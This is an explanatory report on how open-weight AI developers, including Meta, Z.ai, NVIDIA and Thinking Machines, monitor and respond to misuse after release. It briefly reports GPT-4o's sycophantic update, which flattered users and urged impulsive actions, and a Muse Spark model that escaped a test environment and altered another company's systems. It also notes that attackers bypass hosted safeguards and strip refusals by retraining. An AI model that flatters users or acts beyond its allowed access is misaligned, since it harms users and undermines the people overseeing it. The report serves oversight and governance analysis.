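# Monitoring and Responding to Misuse of Open-Weight AI Models After Release

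## What a developer gives up when it publishes a model's weights

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, often many billions of them, and anyone who has them can run the model on a computer with enough memory. Meta has released its Llama models this way, as have the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba with theirs, and in August 2025 OpenAI published its first open-weight models since GPT-2 in 2019. Most developers hold back the training code and data, and some attach restrictive licence terms, although many people call such models open source. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies, puts the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones, whose developers keep the weights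 private.

Researchers and small organisations value open-weight models because they can adapt them cheaply, test them independently and keep sensitive data on their own machines. Other people use them to do harm. In an update to the same review, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) reported that modified open-weight image generators had become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The developer may never learn of such use, and if it does, responding is difficult because the model is running on other people's computers.

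### Hosted access and open weights

The usual alternative to publishing weights is hosted access. The provider keeps the weights on servers it controls, and people send requests through an app or a programming interface (API), which lets other software send them. Every request passes through the provider's systems, so the provider can log it, filter it, ban the account behind it or replace the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) adds identity checks on customers. None of these controls carries over reliably to a downloaded copy. A developer can publish a content filter alongside the weights, but whoever runs the model decides whether to use it.

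Casper and colleagues illustrate the difference with two OpenAI releases from 2025. The first was an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind the ChatGPT chatbot. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. Staff monitored early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, which reduced much of the effect. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, and about 24 hours later it had replaced the faulty one for all users.

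The second release was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight language model that OpenAI published on 5 August 2025. Casper and colleagues counted over 3 million downloads a month from one website alone, and OpenAI had no way to reverse the release. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), published with the weights, warned that determined attackers could retrain the models for harm and that the company would then be unable to add safeguards or revoke access.

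The comparison between GPT-4o and gpt-oss-120b concerns what OpenAI could do in each case, not the harms involved, because sycophancy was a fault in the model rather than misuse, and nobody had shown that gpt-oss-120b needed recalling. Hosting gave OpenAI the chance to correct a mistake for all users within days of making it, but it did not make the company vigilant. Some of its expert testers had felt before launch that the updated GPT-4o was slightly off, and OpenAI launched it anyway because the users in a small trial liked it. Casper and colleagues credit outside evaluators with finding the problem, while OpenAI's account emphasizes its own monitoring. Attackers can also bypass hosted safeguards. In results that developers had reported by mid-2025, Bengio and colleagues found that skilled attackers with ten attempts succeeded about half the time.

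OpenAI had to check gpt-oss-120b before release. Its staff retrained a private copy, as an attacker might, to make it as capable as they could in biology, chemistry and cyberattacks. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even this version fell short of the company's "High" capability level. The test was more demanding than what most open-weight developers have reported. But the result is still a forecast of what other people will manage with the same weights and later techniques, and if it is wrong, the weights will still be in circulation.

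### One model's path from upload to a private computer

The same model can serve to show who holds a record at each stage of an open-weight release.

An open-weight release begins on a model hub, a website that hosts models for download. Hugging Face is the largest, and others include ModelScope and Civitai. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hugging Face held 2,669,509 public models on 28 February 2026. OpenAI's developer page for *gpt-oss-120b* links to Hugging Face for the weights, which take up about 61 gigabytes. At this point the record is public and nearly complete. Anyone can open OpenAI's repository and see which account uploaded the files, when OpenAI's staff changed them, and that OpenAI offers them under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence and a very short usage policy.

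When people download the files, the hub's servers record the requests, but the totals are less informative than they seem. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* page, the site counts each request for certain files, usually a small configuration file, and does not remove repeat requests from the same user. A company whose servers download the model again every night adds about thirty downloads a month, while someone who downloads it once and copies it to a thousand machines adds one. A model with three million downloads a month is therefore heavily used in some way, but the developer can't tell from the total how many people are using it.

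A publisher that pays can see a little more than the public. Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* service gives subscribing organisations daily totals for each model. The company also offers its largest customers an exported log with one line per request, showing the time, the country and region, the software that made the request, and an irreversible code in place of the user's account or internet address. A developer could use this log to estimate how many separate users it has and where they are, but not to learn who they are or what they want the model for.

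A developer can gate a model, which means each downloader must first request access and share a username and email address. The developer then has a list of who downloaded the model, assuming people gave real names. But anyone on the list can pass the files to people who aren't on it.

The third stage is modification, in which a user trains the model further on new examples or merges its weights with those of another model to produce a derivative. This takes far less equipment than the original training did. OpenAI tells users that they can retrain gpt-oss-120b on a single server with Nvidia's H100 chips, and the smaller gpt-oss-20b on consumer hardware. Modifying a model at home leaves no record with anyone. If the user rents a server, the cloud company has a billing record but no particular reason to connect the job with OpenAI.

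After a model's release, other people often compress it, usually by quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model needs less memory and runs faster. OpenAI quantized most of gpt-oss-120b to 4.25 bits per weight before releasing it, so the model's 117 billion parameters fit on one 80-gigabyte graphics processor. Volunteers and companies also convert many models into formats that suit particular programs, then upload these repackaged copies of the same model.

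Researchers do not always distinguish repackaged copies of a model from derivatives that change what it does. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of the Hugging Face ecosystem, counted a model as derived if its maker had taken another model's weights and then trained, merged or quantized them. This definition is sensible for tracing where models come from, but it can mislead anyone judging misuse. If a harmful derivative is repackaged fifty times, the copies show how far it has spread, but only one of the fifty-one uploads involved somebody changing what the model does.

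A re-upload makes the model visible again, under a new name or a new owner. Red Hat AI, for example, keeps its own copy of gpt-oss-120b on Hugging Face, with a separate history of changes. The hub records which account uploaded each copy and when, but it relies mostly on the uploader to identify where the copy came from. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards* guide, the person who publishes a derivative can name its parent in the "base_model" field, which the site uses to link the two pages.

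When people fill in the field for a model's parent, it can be used to trace the model's descendants, but most people don't fill it in. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traced 146 descendants of a single IBM model over five generations. *TensorDex* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined all 2,751,212 models on Hugging Face in March 2026 and found usable information about the parent for only 25.8% of them. The information was missing for 54.3% of the most downloaded fifth of models and for more than 88% of the less popular ones. Some entries are also wrong, because users copy them from other pages or edit them.

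Some models without an entry have no parent to name, so the missing share overstates the number of hidden derivatives. Even so, a developer that searches for descendants of its model will find mainly those whose makers declared them, and a person who has built a derivative for fraud or abuse has an obvious reason not to declare it. Researchers can sometimes find evidence of which original a derivative came from, known as model provenance, by comparing the models' weights. Casper and colleagues note that testing one pair takes few resources, but charting a whole hub with current methods would take millions of comparisons.

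In the last stage, use, a person who wants to run gpt-oss-120b privately can download it through a desktop program such as LM Studio or Ollama. LM Studio's *gpt-oss-120b* page showed about 90,000 downloads on its own counter in one snapshot, and it lists a memory requirement of at least 65 gigabytes. LM Studio (2026) promises in its privacy policy that messages and documents never leave the device when a model runs locally, though the company does learn of searches and downloads. Ollama's *Privacy Policy* (2026) contains a similar promise about prompts. If both companies keep their word, the only record of the user's prompts and the model's outputs is on the user's own disk, and the user can delete it.

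Many companies host open-weight models and sell access to them. These hosts can log requests and close accounts, much as OpenAI can with ChatGPT, but each host decides whether to do so, and OpenAI would have to ask the host for anything it learned. Some hosts have set up their systems so that they cannot see what users write. The search company DuckDuckGo, for example, offers gpt-oss-120b through a firm called Tinfoil, which processes conversations inside sealed-off hardware that its own staff cannot read.

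### Observing, acting and promising

A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses control over the copies that already exist, and nobody can recall them all. How easily a newcomer can get a copy can still be influenced, chiefly by the hubs that host models. Bengio and colleagues judge that deleting a model from a hub puts a significant barrier in front of many casual wrongdoers, who may not know where else to look. A motivated person can still find a copy that someone saved or uploaded elsewhere.

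For open-weight models, those who detect misuse may therefore be unable to stop it. A provider of hosted access can do both. After an open-weight release, an outside researcher may find a harmful derivative but have no power over it, while the hub that could delete it has not noticed it. The developer may learn of it from the news. Post-release monitoring means gathering evidence about derivatives, use and harm, and it can continue even if no one can act on the evidence. A hub can also act on a single complaint without monitoring anything.

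A response commitment is a developer's stated promise to take a particular action when monitoring finds a problem. A developer may publish one and neglect it, or watch its models closely without having promised to. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded open-weight model families of 2025. None mentioned methods for tracing derivatives or a staged release, in which a developer widens access step by step, and only OpenAI had reported tests on deliberately retrained versions. The researchers warn that a practice missing from a report may still exist inside the company. When a company does publish commitments, outsiders need separate evidence that it carried them out.

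A developer that has found misuse and wants to act has five main levers left.

- Licence terms can forbid particular uses and give the developer a legal claim against a violator whom it can identify.
- A request to a hub can lead to a takedown, the removal of a derivative or copy from that site.
- A corrected version can replace a faulty one for users who choose to switch, and Hugging Face lets publishers add a link from the old model's page to the new one.
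- Warnings can reach people who are better placed to intervene, such as hosting companies, other developers, likely victims and the police.
- The next release is still under the developer's control, so it can delay that model, change its training, open it to a small group first or keep the weights back.

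## What Meta's safety frameworks promise after release

A safety framework is a developer's published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models. Meta issued version 1.1 of its first safety framework, the *Frontier AI Framework*, in February 2025 (Meta, 2025). Version 2, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, replaced it on 7 April 2026.

Both documents deal mainly with the period before release. Meta's staff identify ways someone could use a model to cause a catastrophe, test whether the model would help, and rate its risk as moderate, high or critical. Meta would not release a high-risk model under version 1.1, but under version 2 it may do so if it has validated safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. Meta therefore relies more on safeguards that must keep working after release.

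Meta limits both frameworks to catastrophic risks: cyberattacks and very large scams, chemical and biological weapons, and, in version 2, loss of human control over AI. The harm must also be impossible to cause on the same scale without such AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Much of the known misuse of open-weight models, including sexual abuse imagery, falls outside these limits. Meta says it handles other risks through its wider AI governance.

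The table lists the clauses that bear on a model after its release, with their section numbers.

| Clause | Trigger | Who acts | Action | Deadline | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1.1, community assessment (2.2) | None | Outside researchers | None by Meta | None | Nothing |
| Version 1.1, observing deployed models (5.1) | Changes in technology or understanding | Meta | Update the framework; perhaps test some models again | None | Whether a new version appears |
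| Version 1.1, monitoring research (5.2) | None | Meta | Work on ways to monitor open models | None | Only what Meta publishes |
| Version 2, report updates (2.2.2) | A change that materially alters the risk assessment, such as a major incident or a move to open release | Director of Alignment and Risk | Update the model's preparedness report | "Promptly" | Whether an update appears, if the trigger is public |
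| Version 2, incident response (2.3.2) | An incident that Meta identifies | Meta; no named post | Run a response programme and report critical incidents "as appropriate" | None | Very little |
| Version 2, incidents with other models (2.1.3) | A planned deployment | Reviewers, then the Chief AI Officer or the Director | Include reported incidents in the analysis of remaining risk | Before deployment | Only what Meta describes in its report |
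| Version 2, monitoring safeguards (4.2.1, 4.2.2) | Deployment | Meta | Check that safeguards work; watch Meta's products for malicious cyber use | None | Very little |
| Version 2, framework review (5.1) | Reasonable grounds to think the framework inadequate or not followed, or the passage of a year | Director and Chief AI Officer | Revise, justify and publish | Twelve months at most | Whether a new version appears on time |
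| Version 2, monitoring research (5.2) | None | Meta | Work on ways to monitor deployed models | None | Only what Meta publishes |

### Version 1.1 and the community's assessments

In version 1.1 of its framework, Meta argued that publishing weights lets "the broader community" assess a model's capabilities independently, and that this would make Meta's models safer and improve risk evaluation generally. The first claim is sound, because outsiders can retrain and probe an open-weight model in ways that hosted access seldom allows. But for Meta's models to become safer, the findings have to reach someone at Meta who acts on them, and the framework contains no procedure for that. Meta named no address for reports, no team to read them and no deadline for replying. It also didn't commit to act on any finding, even if a researcher showed that a retrained Llama model gave dangerous help with a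 pathogen.

Meta came closest to accepting a duty after release in section 5.1, where it said that observing models in their deployed context was necessary and that it would update the framework in response. It did not promise to act on models already in use, and said only that it "may choose to reevaluate" some of them. Its examples of safeguards included "response protocols" and a staged release "to prepare the external ecosystem", but Meta did not describe the protocols or say when it would release a model in stages. Version 2 omits both examples.

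Meta may have had internal procedures that it did not include in its public framework. It also acknowledged a weakness by listing better methods for "post-release monitoring of open source AI models" among the subjects needing more research. But a company that lacks good ways to monitor its open models depends heavily on outsiders to tell it what is happening, so the framework's lack of a procedure for hearing from them is more serious.

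### Reports, incidents and deadlines in version 2

Version 2 introduces the preparedness report, a public account of a model's risk assessment, test results and safeguards, and of Meta's reasons for deploying the model. Meta promises to publish one "in a timely manner" for each release of what it calls Frontier AI, whether closed or open. It also promises to update the report promptly when circumstances materially change its earlier assessment. Its two examples are the model's involvement in a major incident and a move from closed deployment to open release.

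The move to open release is a much easier trigger to verify than a major incident, because Meta makes the move itself and everyone can see it. Meta does not define a major incident, and it is unclear whether a stranger's misuse of a derivative model would count. The incident must also change Meta's assessment, and if Meta had assumed before release that attackers would retrain the model, it could reasonably conclude that news of such retraining left the assessment unchanged. When the trigger is met, Meta revises its report, but it does not promise to warn hosting companies, ask hubs for takedowns or hold back its next model.

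Meta describes its incident response programme in a single sentence, which says that it identifies incidents from internal and external sources and reports critical ones as appropriate. External sources matter most for open-weight models, but Meta does not say who these sources are, what makes an incident critical or who receives the report. Outsiders could not tell whether the programme had found no misuse or had not searched for any.

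Only one clause could let misuse of one model affect the release of another. Before deployment, Meta estimates the risk that remains with safeguards in place, taking into account reported incidents from "other relevant models". Meta decides which models are relevant and how much the incidents count. Preparedness reports must also include evidence of risks seen in any earlier deployment, so if a model is hosted first, Meta can have a record of real use when it decides whether to release the weights. That record would show what people tried to do with the safeguards in place, but it would be a poorer guide to what they might do without them.

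Meta's firmest commitment is to review the framework every year. Fourteen months passed between the first framework and version 2, but Meta did not break the twelve-month limit because the limit is new. Outsiders will be able to check the next review in April 2027. Only Meta's staff can see whether the company complies with most of the other clauses. The company says it is developing a protocol for employees to report violations confidentially, with protection against retaliation. Those reports would go to Meta's internal governance function and to the two executives responsible for carrying out the framework.

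### Open weights in sections 4 and 5

Meta sets a stricter test for open-weight models than for hosted ones. For hosted models, its testers consider attackers who can only send requests to the model. For open-weight models, they also consider attackers who can train the model further, and they train it themselves in dangerous subjects to estimate the most it could do. This is a serious commitment, similar to what OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120b, but all of the work happens before release.

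The monitoring in section 4 suits models on Meta's own servers. Meta says it will watch for malicious cyber use "across our products". The protections it lists for models with strong cyber capabilities include rate limits, identity controls and logging, but anyone running a downloaded copy can leave these out. For chemical and biological risks, Meta promises to keep monitoring whether its safeguards work after deployment, and to ensure that models consistently refuse requests that use the latest known attacks. It can do this for a hosted model, but not for copies already downloaded. Meta also says that models that reach certain capability thresholds need safeguards throughout their lifecycle, but it does not explain how it would maintain them on other people's computers.

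Under section 3.3.1, a model with minor modifications keeps the risk level of the original and needs at least equivalent safeguards. This appears to cover only Meta's own modifications, not derivatives made by others, because Meta defines Frontier AI as models that it is itself developing for deployment.

Meta does not say outright in sections 4 and 5 that it cannot monitor downloaded copies. It comes closest in section 5.2, in a list of research subjects, but the wording there has become vaguer. Version 2 changed version 1.1's "post-release monitoring of open source AI models" to "post-deployment monitoring of models". Meta's glossary still counts open releases as deployments, so the new wording covers them, but a reader of version 2 alone would not learn that open models pose a particular difficulty. Meta's log of key changes does not mention the edit. In their own framework, the Chinese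 developer Z.ai and the safety organisation Concordia AI cite Meta's document as acknowledging the monitoring gap. That is a fair reading of version 1.1, but version 2 gives it less support.

Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), published the day after version 2, says that the company's standards apply to open models, models offered through an API and closed models. It also says that Meta monitors live traffic because no evaluation is exhaustive. That reasoning applies equally to downloaded copies, but Meta cannot see their traffic.

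### Muse Glimmer

Meta released Muse Glimmer, its first open-weight release under version 2, on 10 August 2026. Muse Glimmer is a family of small models that Meta designed to run on a laptop (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*). Meta made them by distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one, here the hosted model Muse Spark. Meta's *Muse Glimmer Model Card* (2026) lists the licence as Apache 2.0, the same permissive licence that OpenAI chose for gpt-oss-120b.

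*Optime 30B*, a page for another model by the Hugging Face user arpecious, reproduces the text of the card. In the card, Meta states that Muse Glimmer is not Frontier AI under the framework because it is generally less capable than Muse Spark. Meta therefore did not have to publish a preparedness report for Muse Glimmer, or an update if somebody misused it.

Meta assessed Muse Glimmer anyway, "as a matter of prudence", and rated its risk moderate or lower in all three areas. In chemistry and biology tests, the model scored below Kimi K3, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on all six benchmarks in the card. Meta concluded that releasing Muse Glimmer was unlikely to enable new threats. It inferred the other two ratings, for cyberattacks and loss of control, from Muse Spark's, which were the same, because Muse Glimmer is broadly weaker.

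The inference is reasonable for general ability, but it may not cover retraining. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* assesses the model's deployment in Meta's assistant, Meta AI. The framework calls for tests on retrained versions when Meta plans to release weights or let customers retrain a model, and a closed deployment involves neither. So Muse Glimmer's cyber rating may rest on tests of a model that outsiders could not retrain, even though anyone can retrain Muse Glimmer. The card reports no tests on a retrained Muse Glimmer.

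It also doesn't describe any monitoring. Meta advises developers to add their own safeguards and run their own safety tests, and it asks for feedback, comments and bug reports through its Hugging Face page. Someone could use that page to report misuse, but Meta doesn't ask for such reports or say what it would do with them. The copied card shows how little control Meta has over its own safety information. It puts Meta's risk ratings on the page for Optime 30B, a model that Meta did not upload and that had ten downloads in the preceding month.

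### Muse Spark 1.2

On the day it released Muse Glimmer, Meta also promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) gave the timetable as "the next few weeks". Meta released the model just over nine weeks later, on 15 October, under the name Muse Spark Open, as PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms.

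Muse Spark Open was a move from closed to open release, which Meta had given as a reason to update a preparedness report. In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Meta says it gave the model extra safety training because the weights would be public, and that the model met its framework's thresholds for release. On the day of the announcement, Meta published a model card with detailed results and described the full evaluation report as "available soon". By contrast, Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), on an earlier hosted version, is dated 9 July, the day customers gained API access to that model.

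Meta never defined "promptly" or "in a timely manner", so an outsider cannot show that the delay broke a promise. The delay still matters because people had already downloaded the weights before outside experts could check the full report for flaws.

Meta's announcement also doesn't say whether Muse Spark Open passed because of its safeguards or would have passed without them, and it refers readers to the model card. Muse Spark 1.1 had reached the high-risk threshold before Meta applied safeguards, and Meta released it saying that several layers of safeguards reduced the risk. If Muse Spark Open was equally capable, version 2 would require its safeguards to withstand attackers who can retrain it. Their durability would matter much less if the model fell below the threshold without them. The announcement attributes the thresholds to a "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework", a name that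 appears in neither earlier framework, so the promises in version 2 may no longer be current.

Meta had meanwhile disclosed an incident that might have tested two of those promises. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) recounts that Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet during cybersecurity testing because the outside testing firm, Irregular, had misconfigured its system. The model then altered another company's internal systems. Meta disclosed this on 5 August, about four weeks after it had opened the model to API customers. The case involved a hosted model's behaviour in a test rather than misuse of open weights, but it could plausibly count as a major incident for Muse Spark 1.1, and as a reported incident from a relevant model when Meta decided whether to release the weights of 1.2. The 1.1 report carries its launch date, which does not show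 whether Meta revised it afterwards. Meta's announcement of Muse Spark Open does not mention the incident.

Muse Spark Open offers more opportunities for monitoring than Muse Glimmer. It has 816 billion parameters, and Meta suggests running it at home on two Mac Studio computers with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each, so many people will probably use it through a hosting company instead. Meta names seven platforms that offered it through an API at launch, including Together AI and Fireworks AI. The software company Mixpeek lists the Hugging Face download as gated. Meta does not say in its announcement whether it reviews the access requests or has asked the hosts to share reports of misuse. The only news it requests from users is posts on the Hugging Face forums about what they have built.

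## What Z.ai and other open-weight developers promise after release

In November 2026 Z.ai, the developer of the GLM models, published *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which it wrote with Concordia AI, an independent social enterprise. The framework is much more open than Meta's about the limits of monitoring. It says that developers who publish weights can no longer watch deployments, detect patterns of abuse or trace a particular misuse to its source. It suggests several ways of working around this, but it is unclear whether Z.ai has to follow any of them.

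### Green, yellow and red zones

The framework covers general-purpose models whose abilities in dangerous subjects approach or match those of the most advanced models. A developer sorts each model into a zone based on the risk that would remain after safeguards.

- A green model poses a broadly acceptable risk, even if someone removes its refusals. The developer can publish the weights with documentation, and should monitor the model's impact "via available feedback channels".
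- A yellow model poses a tolerable risk only if the developer and the hosting platforms both take precautions. The developer should widen access in stages, admit only vetted users, or offer hosted access while it decides about the weights.
- A red model has crossed a limit that Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Lab set in an earlier framework, for example on cyberattacks or biological weapons. The developer should suspend or postpone the release and evaluate the model again.

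Open weights make the most difference in the yellow zone. The earlier framework let developers manage a yellow model by checking who its customers were, filtering requests and overseeing where people deployed it. These measures depend on the developer controlling the connection between the user and the model, so Tse and colleagues replace them with limits on the release itself.

To choose a zone, a developer considers where people will run the model, who might misuse it, what it could do after retraining, and how well society could withstand the harm. A model crosses the threshold when the danger exceeds what society can absorb. A released model can therefore change zones even if its weights stay the same. A cheaper method of retraining could move it towards red, and better defences against cyberattacks could move it back.

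If a released model becomes red, "mitigation must shift to ecosystem-level responses". Tse and colleagues do not define the phrase. Elsewhere they discuss tools for tracing derivatives and expect hubs and hosting companies to take over identity checks and usage monitoring. The rule does not specify who reclassifies a model, what evidence they need or whom they must tell. It also does not require the developer to take the steps still available to it, such as holding back its next model.

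Some of this vagueness is understandable, because an industry-wide framework cannot name the responsible person at each company. But Z.ai could have published a short statement of what its own staff would do.

### Looking for misuse indirectly

Tse and colleagues suggest looking for signs of misuse in places developers can still see. A developer can study abuse of comparable hosted models, whose providers have logs, and infer what people may be doing with downloaded ones. If many customers of a hosted model ask it for phishing emails, people with private copies are probably doing the same. Z.ai could do some of this with its own logs, because it also offers its models through an API. But the logs would be a biased sample, because people who expect a provider to ban them have a reason to use a private copy from the start.

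Developers can also inspect the derivatives that people upload to public hubs. Tse and colleagues point out that ordinary users don't need the skill to remove a model's safeguards, because a more capable team can do it once and upload the result for everyone. Finding that one upload could therefore be more useful than identifying many individual users. But the TensorDex study showed that most uploads don't name their parent model, and derivatives kept on private computers don't appear on hubs.

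The last suggestion is that developers and others share early warnings and coordinate their responses to incidents, which could help people who notice misuse reach those who can act on it. Tse and colleagues do not propose who would run such a system or what its members would have to report. They accept that none of these methods lets developers see downstream use, and say only that the methods can reveal "classes of misuse". For example, a developer might learn that criminals use models like its own for fraud without learning which derivative they use.

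### Advice and obligations

Nothing in the framework clearly binds Z.ai. Tse and colleagues address AI developers in general, and they mostly write "we recommend" or "developers should". For example, they recommend that developers keep monitoring models after deployment to guide the next generation of systems. If Z.ai followed this advice, misuse of one GLM model could affect the release of another.

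The wording is firmer in the table of zones, where a green release "requires" monitoring and the response to a newly red model "must" shift. These would be rules for a company that had adopted the framework, but the document does not state that Z.ai has adopted it, name anyone at Z.ai who is responsible for it, or give a date when it takes effect. Its clearest commitment is that the authors will update their list of risks as new ones emerge. Meta's framework has many gaps, but it at least commits Meta to a yearly review and names the executives in charge.

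Three of the framework's eight contributors work at Z.ai, and the framework uses the staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as an example of its approach. Outsiders can reasonably compare future GLM releases with the framework and criticise Z.ai if it ignores advice it helped to write, but the framework is not a promise by Z.ai to follow that advice.

### Thinking Machines and learning from each release

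The US company Thinking Machines published a statement of its approach, *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, in July 2026, after releasing two open-weight language models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. The company's stated principle for future decisions is to choose, at each step, the most open option that the evidence supports, and to "let each release inform the next".

The company describes a staged release in which a small group gets hosted access first, then the public does, with monitoring. Customers may also retrain the model on the company's servers, where staff can watch what they do and revoke access. The company may eventually publish the weights, but this step is not automatic. Defenders can use the earlier stages to repair their systems, and the company can look for patterns of misuse that might grow once its controls are gone.

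This is a better plan for gathering evidence than publishing the weights and waiting for news, but almost all of the evidence would come from hosted use. The phrase "let each release inform the next" could cover downloaded copies, but Thinking Machines does not explain how it would learn about misuse of Inkling's downloaded weights, and its statement gives no address for reporting any.

Thinking Machines does not commit to stopping, either. It calls the statement "not a complete release standard" and lists questions it has yet to answer, including what changes in a model's capability or accessibility should lead it to pause widening access. It plans to publish a fuller framework with "stop conditions" as it learns from Inkling and later models. Until it does, outsiders cannot predict what finding would make it keep a model's weights private.

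The tests on Inkling show how the company assesses risk for now. Its staff ran their own evaluations and trained versions to comply with harmful requests, and four outside organisations tested the models before release. The staff concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. This comparison is sensible for a single release, since withholding a model does little good if an equally dangerous one is already available. But once Inkling is public, it becomes part of the baseline for the next developer's comparison. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases, even if each looks acceptable alone. They advise developers to review the cumulative trend, which a comparison with the latest rival would miss.

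### NVIDIA's list of possible responses

NVIDIA publishes open-weight models called Nemotron. Its framework contains more possible responses to misuse than Z.ai's or Thinking Machines'. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) describes protocols for handling incidents and sharing information with authorities, along with regular emergency drills. When NVIDIA detects misuse, it can reduce access to a model, return to an earlier version or stop offering it. It can also warn other developers through its security bulletin. As a last resort, it can consider "full market removal or deletion of the model and its components".

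Most of these measures are optional, described with "can" rather than "will", and NVIDIA lets its engineering teams choose the controls that suit their products. Several also become much less effective once the weights are public, and Simkin and colleagues acknowledge that there are fewer ways to reduce risk when a model can be downloaded.

NVIDIA's method of scoring risk makes the difference easier to see. Its staff score each hazard from 1 to 64 with this formula:

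Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Hazards that are permanent, sudden, hard to detect or hard to predict get higher scores. In one example, Simkin and colleagues initially score a model's potential to spread disinformation at 49. Blocking toxic prompts, limiting the rate of requests and adding a hidden watermark lower the score to 5. But someone running a downloaded copy can leave out the prompt filter and the rate limit, and Tse and colleagues note that users of open-weight models can also remove watermarks. Much of the reduction would therefore depend on the user's cooperation.

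NVIDIA does connect harm to later releases. Its staff repeat a risk assessment if a hazard is severe or occurs often. If the product's risk category rises, the next version must meet stricter approval rules before release. In the highest category, an independent committee, such as NVIDIA's AI ethics committee, must approve the assessment. But a wave of fraud could trigger a new assessment without changing the approval rules, because the category depends on the model's intended use, capabilities and autonomy, which might all stay the same.

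It is also uncertain how much of the framework applies to current Nemotron models. When the framework took effect in August 2025, NVIDIA said it was not developing frontier models, which it defined as models that exceed the most advanced ones in existence. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B-A55B-BF16* (2026) describes the model, released on 4 June 2026, as "frontier-scale". The two statements are compatible, because a model can be very large without surpassing every rival. But under this narrow definition, a developer could publish very capable weights for years without releasing a frontier model.

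### Google gives up a right to restrict use

Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, which now cover only Gemma models older than Gemma 4, forbid certain uses and require anyone who shares a copy or derivative to pass on the restrictions. Google reserves the right to restrict, "remotely or otherwise", any use that it reasonably believes breaks the terms. It can also end a violator's licence, after which that person must delete every copy and derivative they have.

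Google has these rights but did not promise to use them. The terms contain no commitment to look for violations and no channel for reporting them. Despite the phrase "remotely or otherwise", Google has no evident way to switch off a copy on a private computer. The terms are more useful against a company or hub that Google can identify, because they give Google contractual grounds to demand the removal of a harmful derivative.

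For Gemma 4, Google replaced these terms with the Apache 2.0 licence, which does not restrict what people use the software for. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) presents the change as a benefit to developers, and it is one, because they get well-understood terms for reuse and modification. The old terms probably did little to deter anonymous criminals, but by dropping them Google gave up a legal means of acting against misuse.

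Google still restricts the use of Gemma 4 when it hosts the model, although no use policy covers copies run on private computers. A reply to Dawid_M's *GEMMA API. Important question* on Google's developer forum explains that the company's Prohibited Use Policy applies because the user reaches the model through Google's API instead of downloading the weights.

### Moonshot, Mistral and a framework that belongs to nobody

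Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2, its 2025 model, adds one condition to the permissive MIT licence. Companies must prominently display the name "Kimi K2" if their product has more than 100 million monthly users or earns more than $20 million a month (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). The condition is unrelated to harm, and the licence contains no promise to monitor for misuse, receive reports or respond to them.

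Moonshot released the weights of a successor, Kimi K3, under a new licence on 27 July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters and is a 1.56-terabyte download, far too large to run on an ordinary computer. Tse and colleagues argue that the cost of running and retraining the largest models means the risk comes mainly from well-resourced actors. Everyone else will probably rely on a hosting company, as with Muse Spark Open.

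The French company Mistral also chose a modified MIT licence for the weights of Mistral Medium 3.5, according to a third-party record by ConductAtlas from April 2026. A developer might make promises elsewhere, so the absence of promises in the licence does not prove that the company does nothing.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wrote its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* for a hypothetical developer. Readers could easily mistake it for a real developer's framework because it refers throughout to "our models" and "our commitments", and one published comparison sets its August 2025 text beside a November revision. Neither version binds any company, and METR does not endorse the example as sufficient. The example does show how a company could word a link between misuse and later decisions. The hypothetical developer would use data from monitoring and serious incidents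 to identify the risks of its models, and would repeat the full assessment of its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

### What developers disclosed about use and harm in 2025

Outsiders need to know what companies have disclosed about their models in use, as well as the plans in their frameworks. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of disclosure, using one flagship model per company, chosen as of May 2025. The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024, but the researchers had replaced more than half of the indicators, so the two tests were quite different.

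Three groups of indicators concern what happens after release. Usage data covers how much people use a model, where and for what. Impact covers who uses it, in which products and with what benefits. Post-deployment monitoring includes incident reporting, protection for outside researchers and feedback from users. The table gives the percentage of available points each company earned.

| Company and model | Access | Usage data | Impact | Post-deployment monitoring |
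|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 4 | Open weights | 0% | 14% | 29% |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | Open weights | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-R1 | Open weights | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| AI21 Labs, Jamba 1.6 | Open weights | 20% | 71% | 71% |
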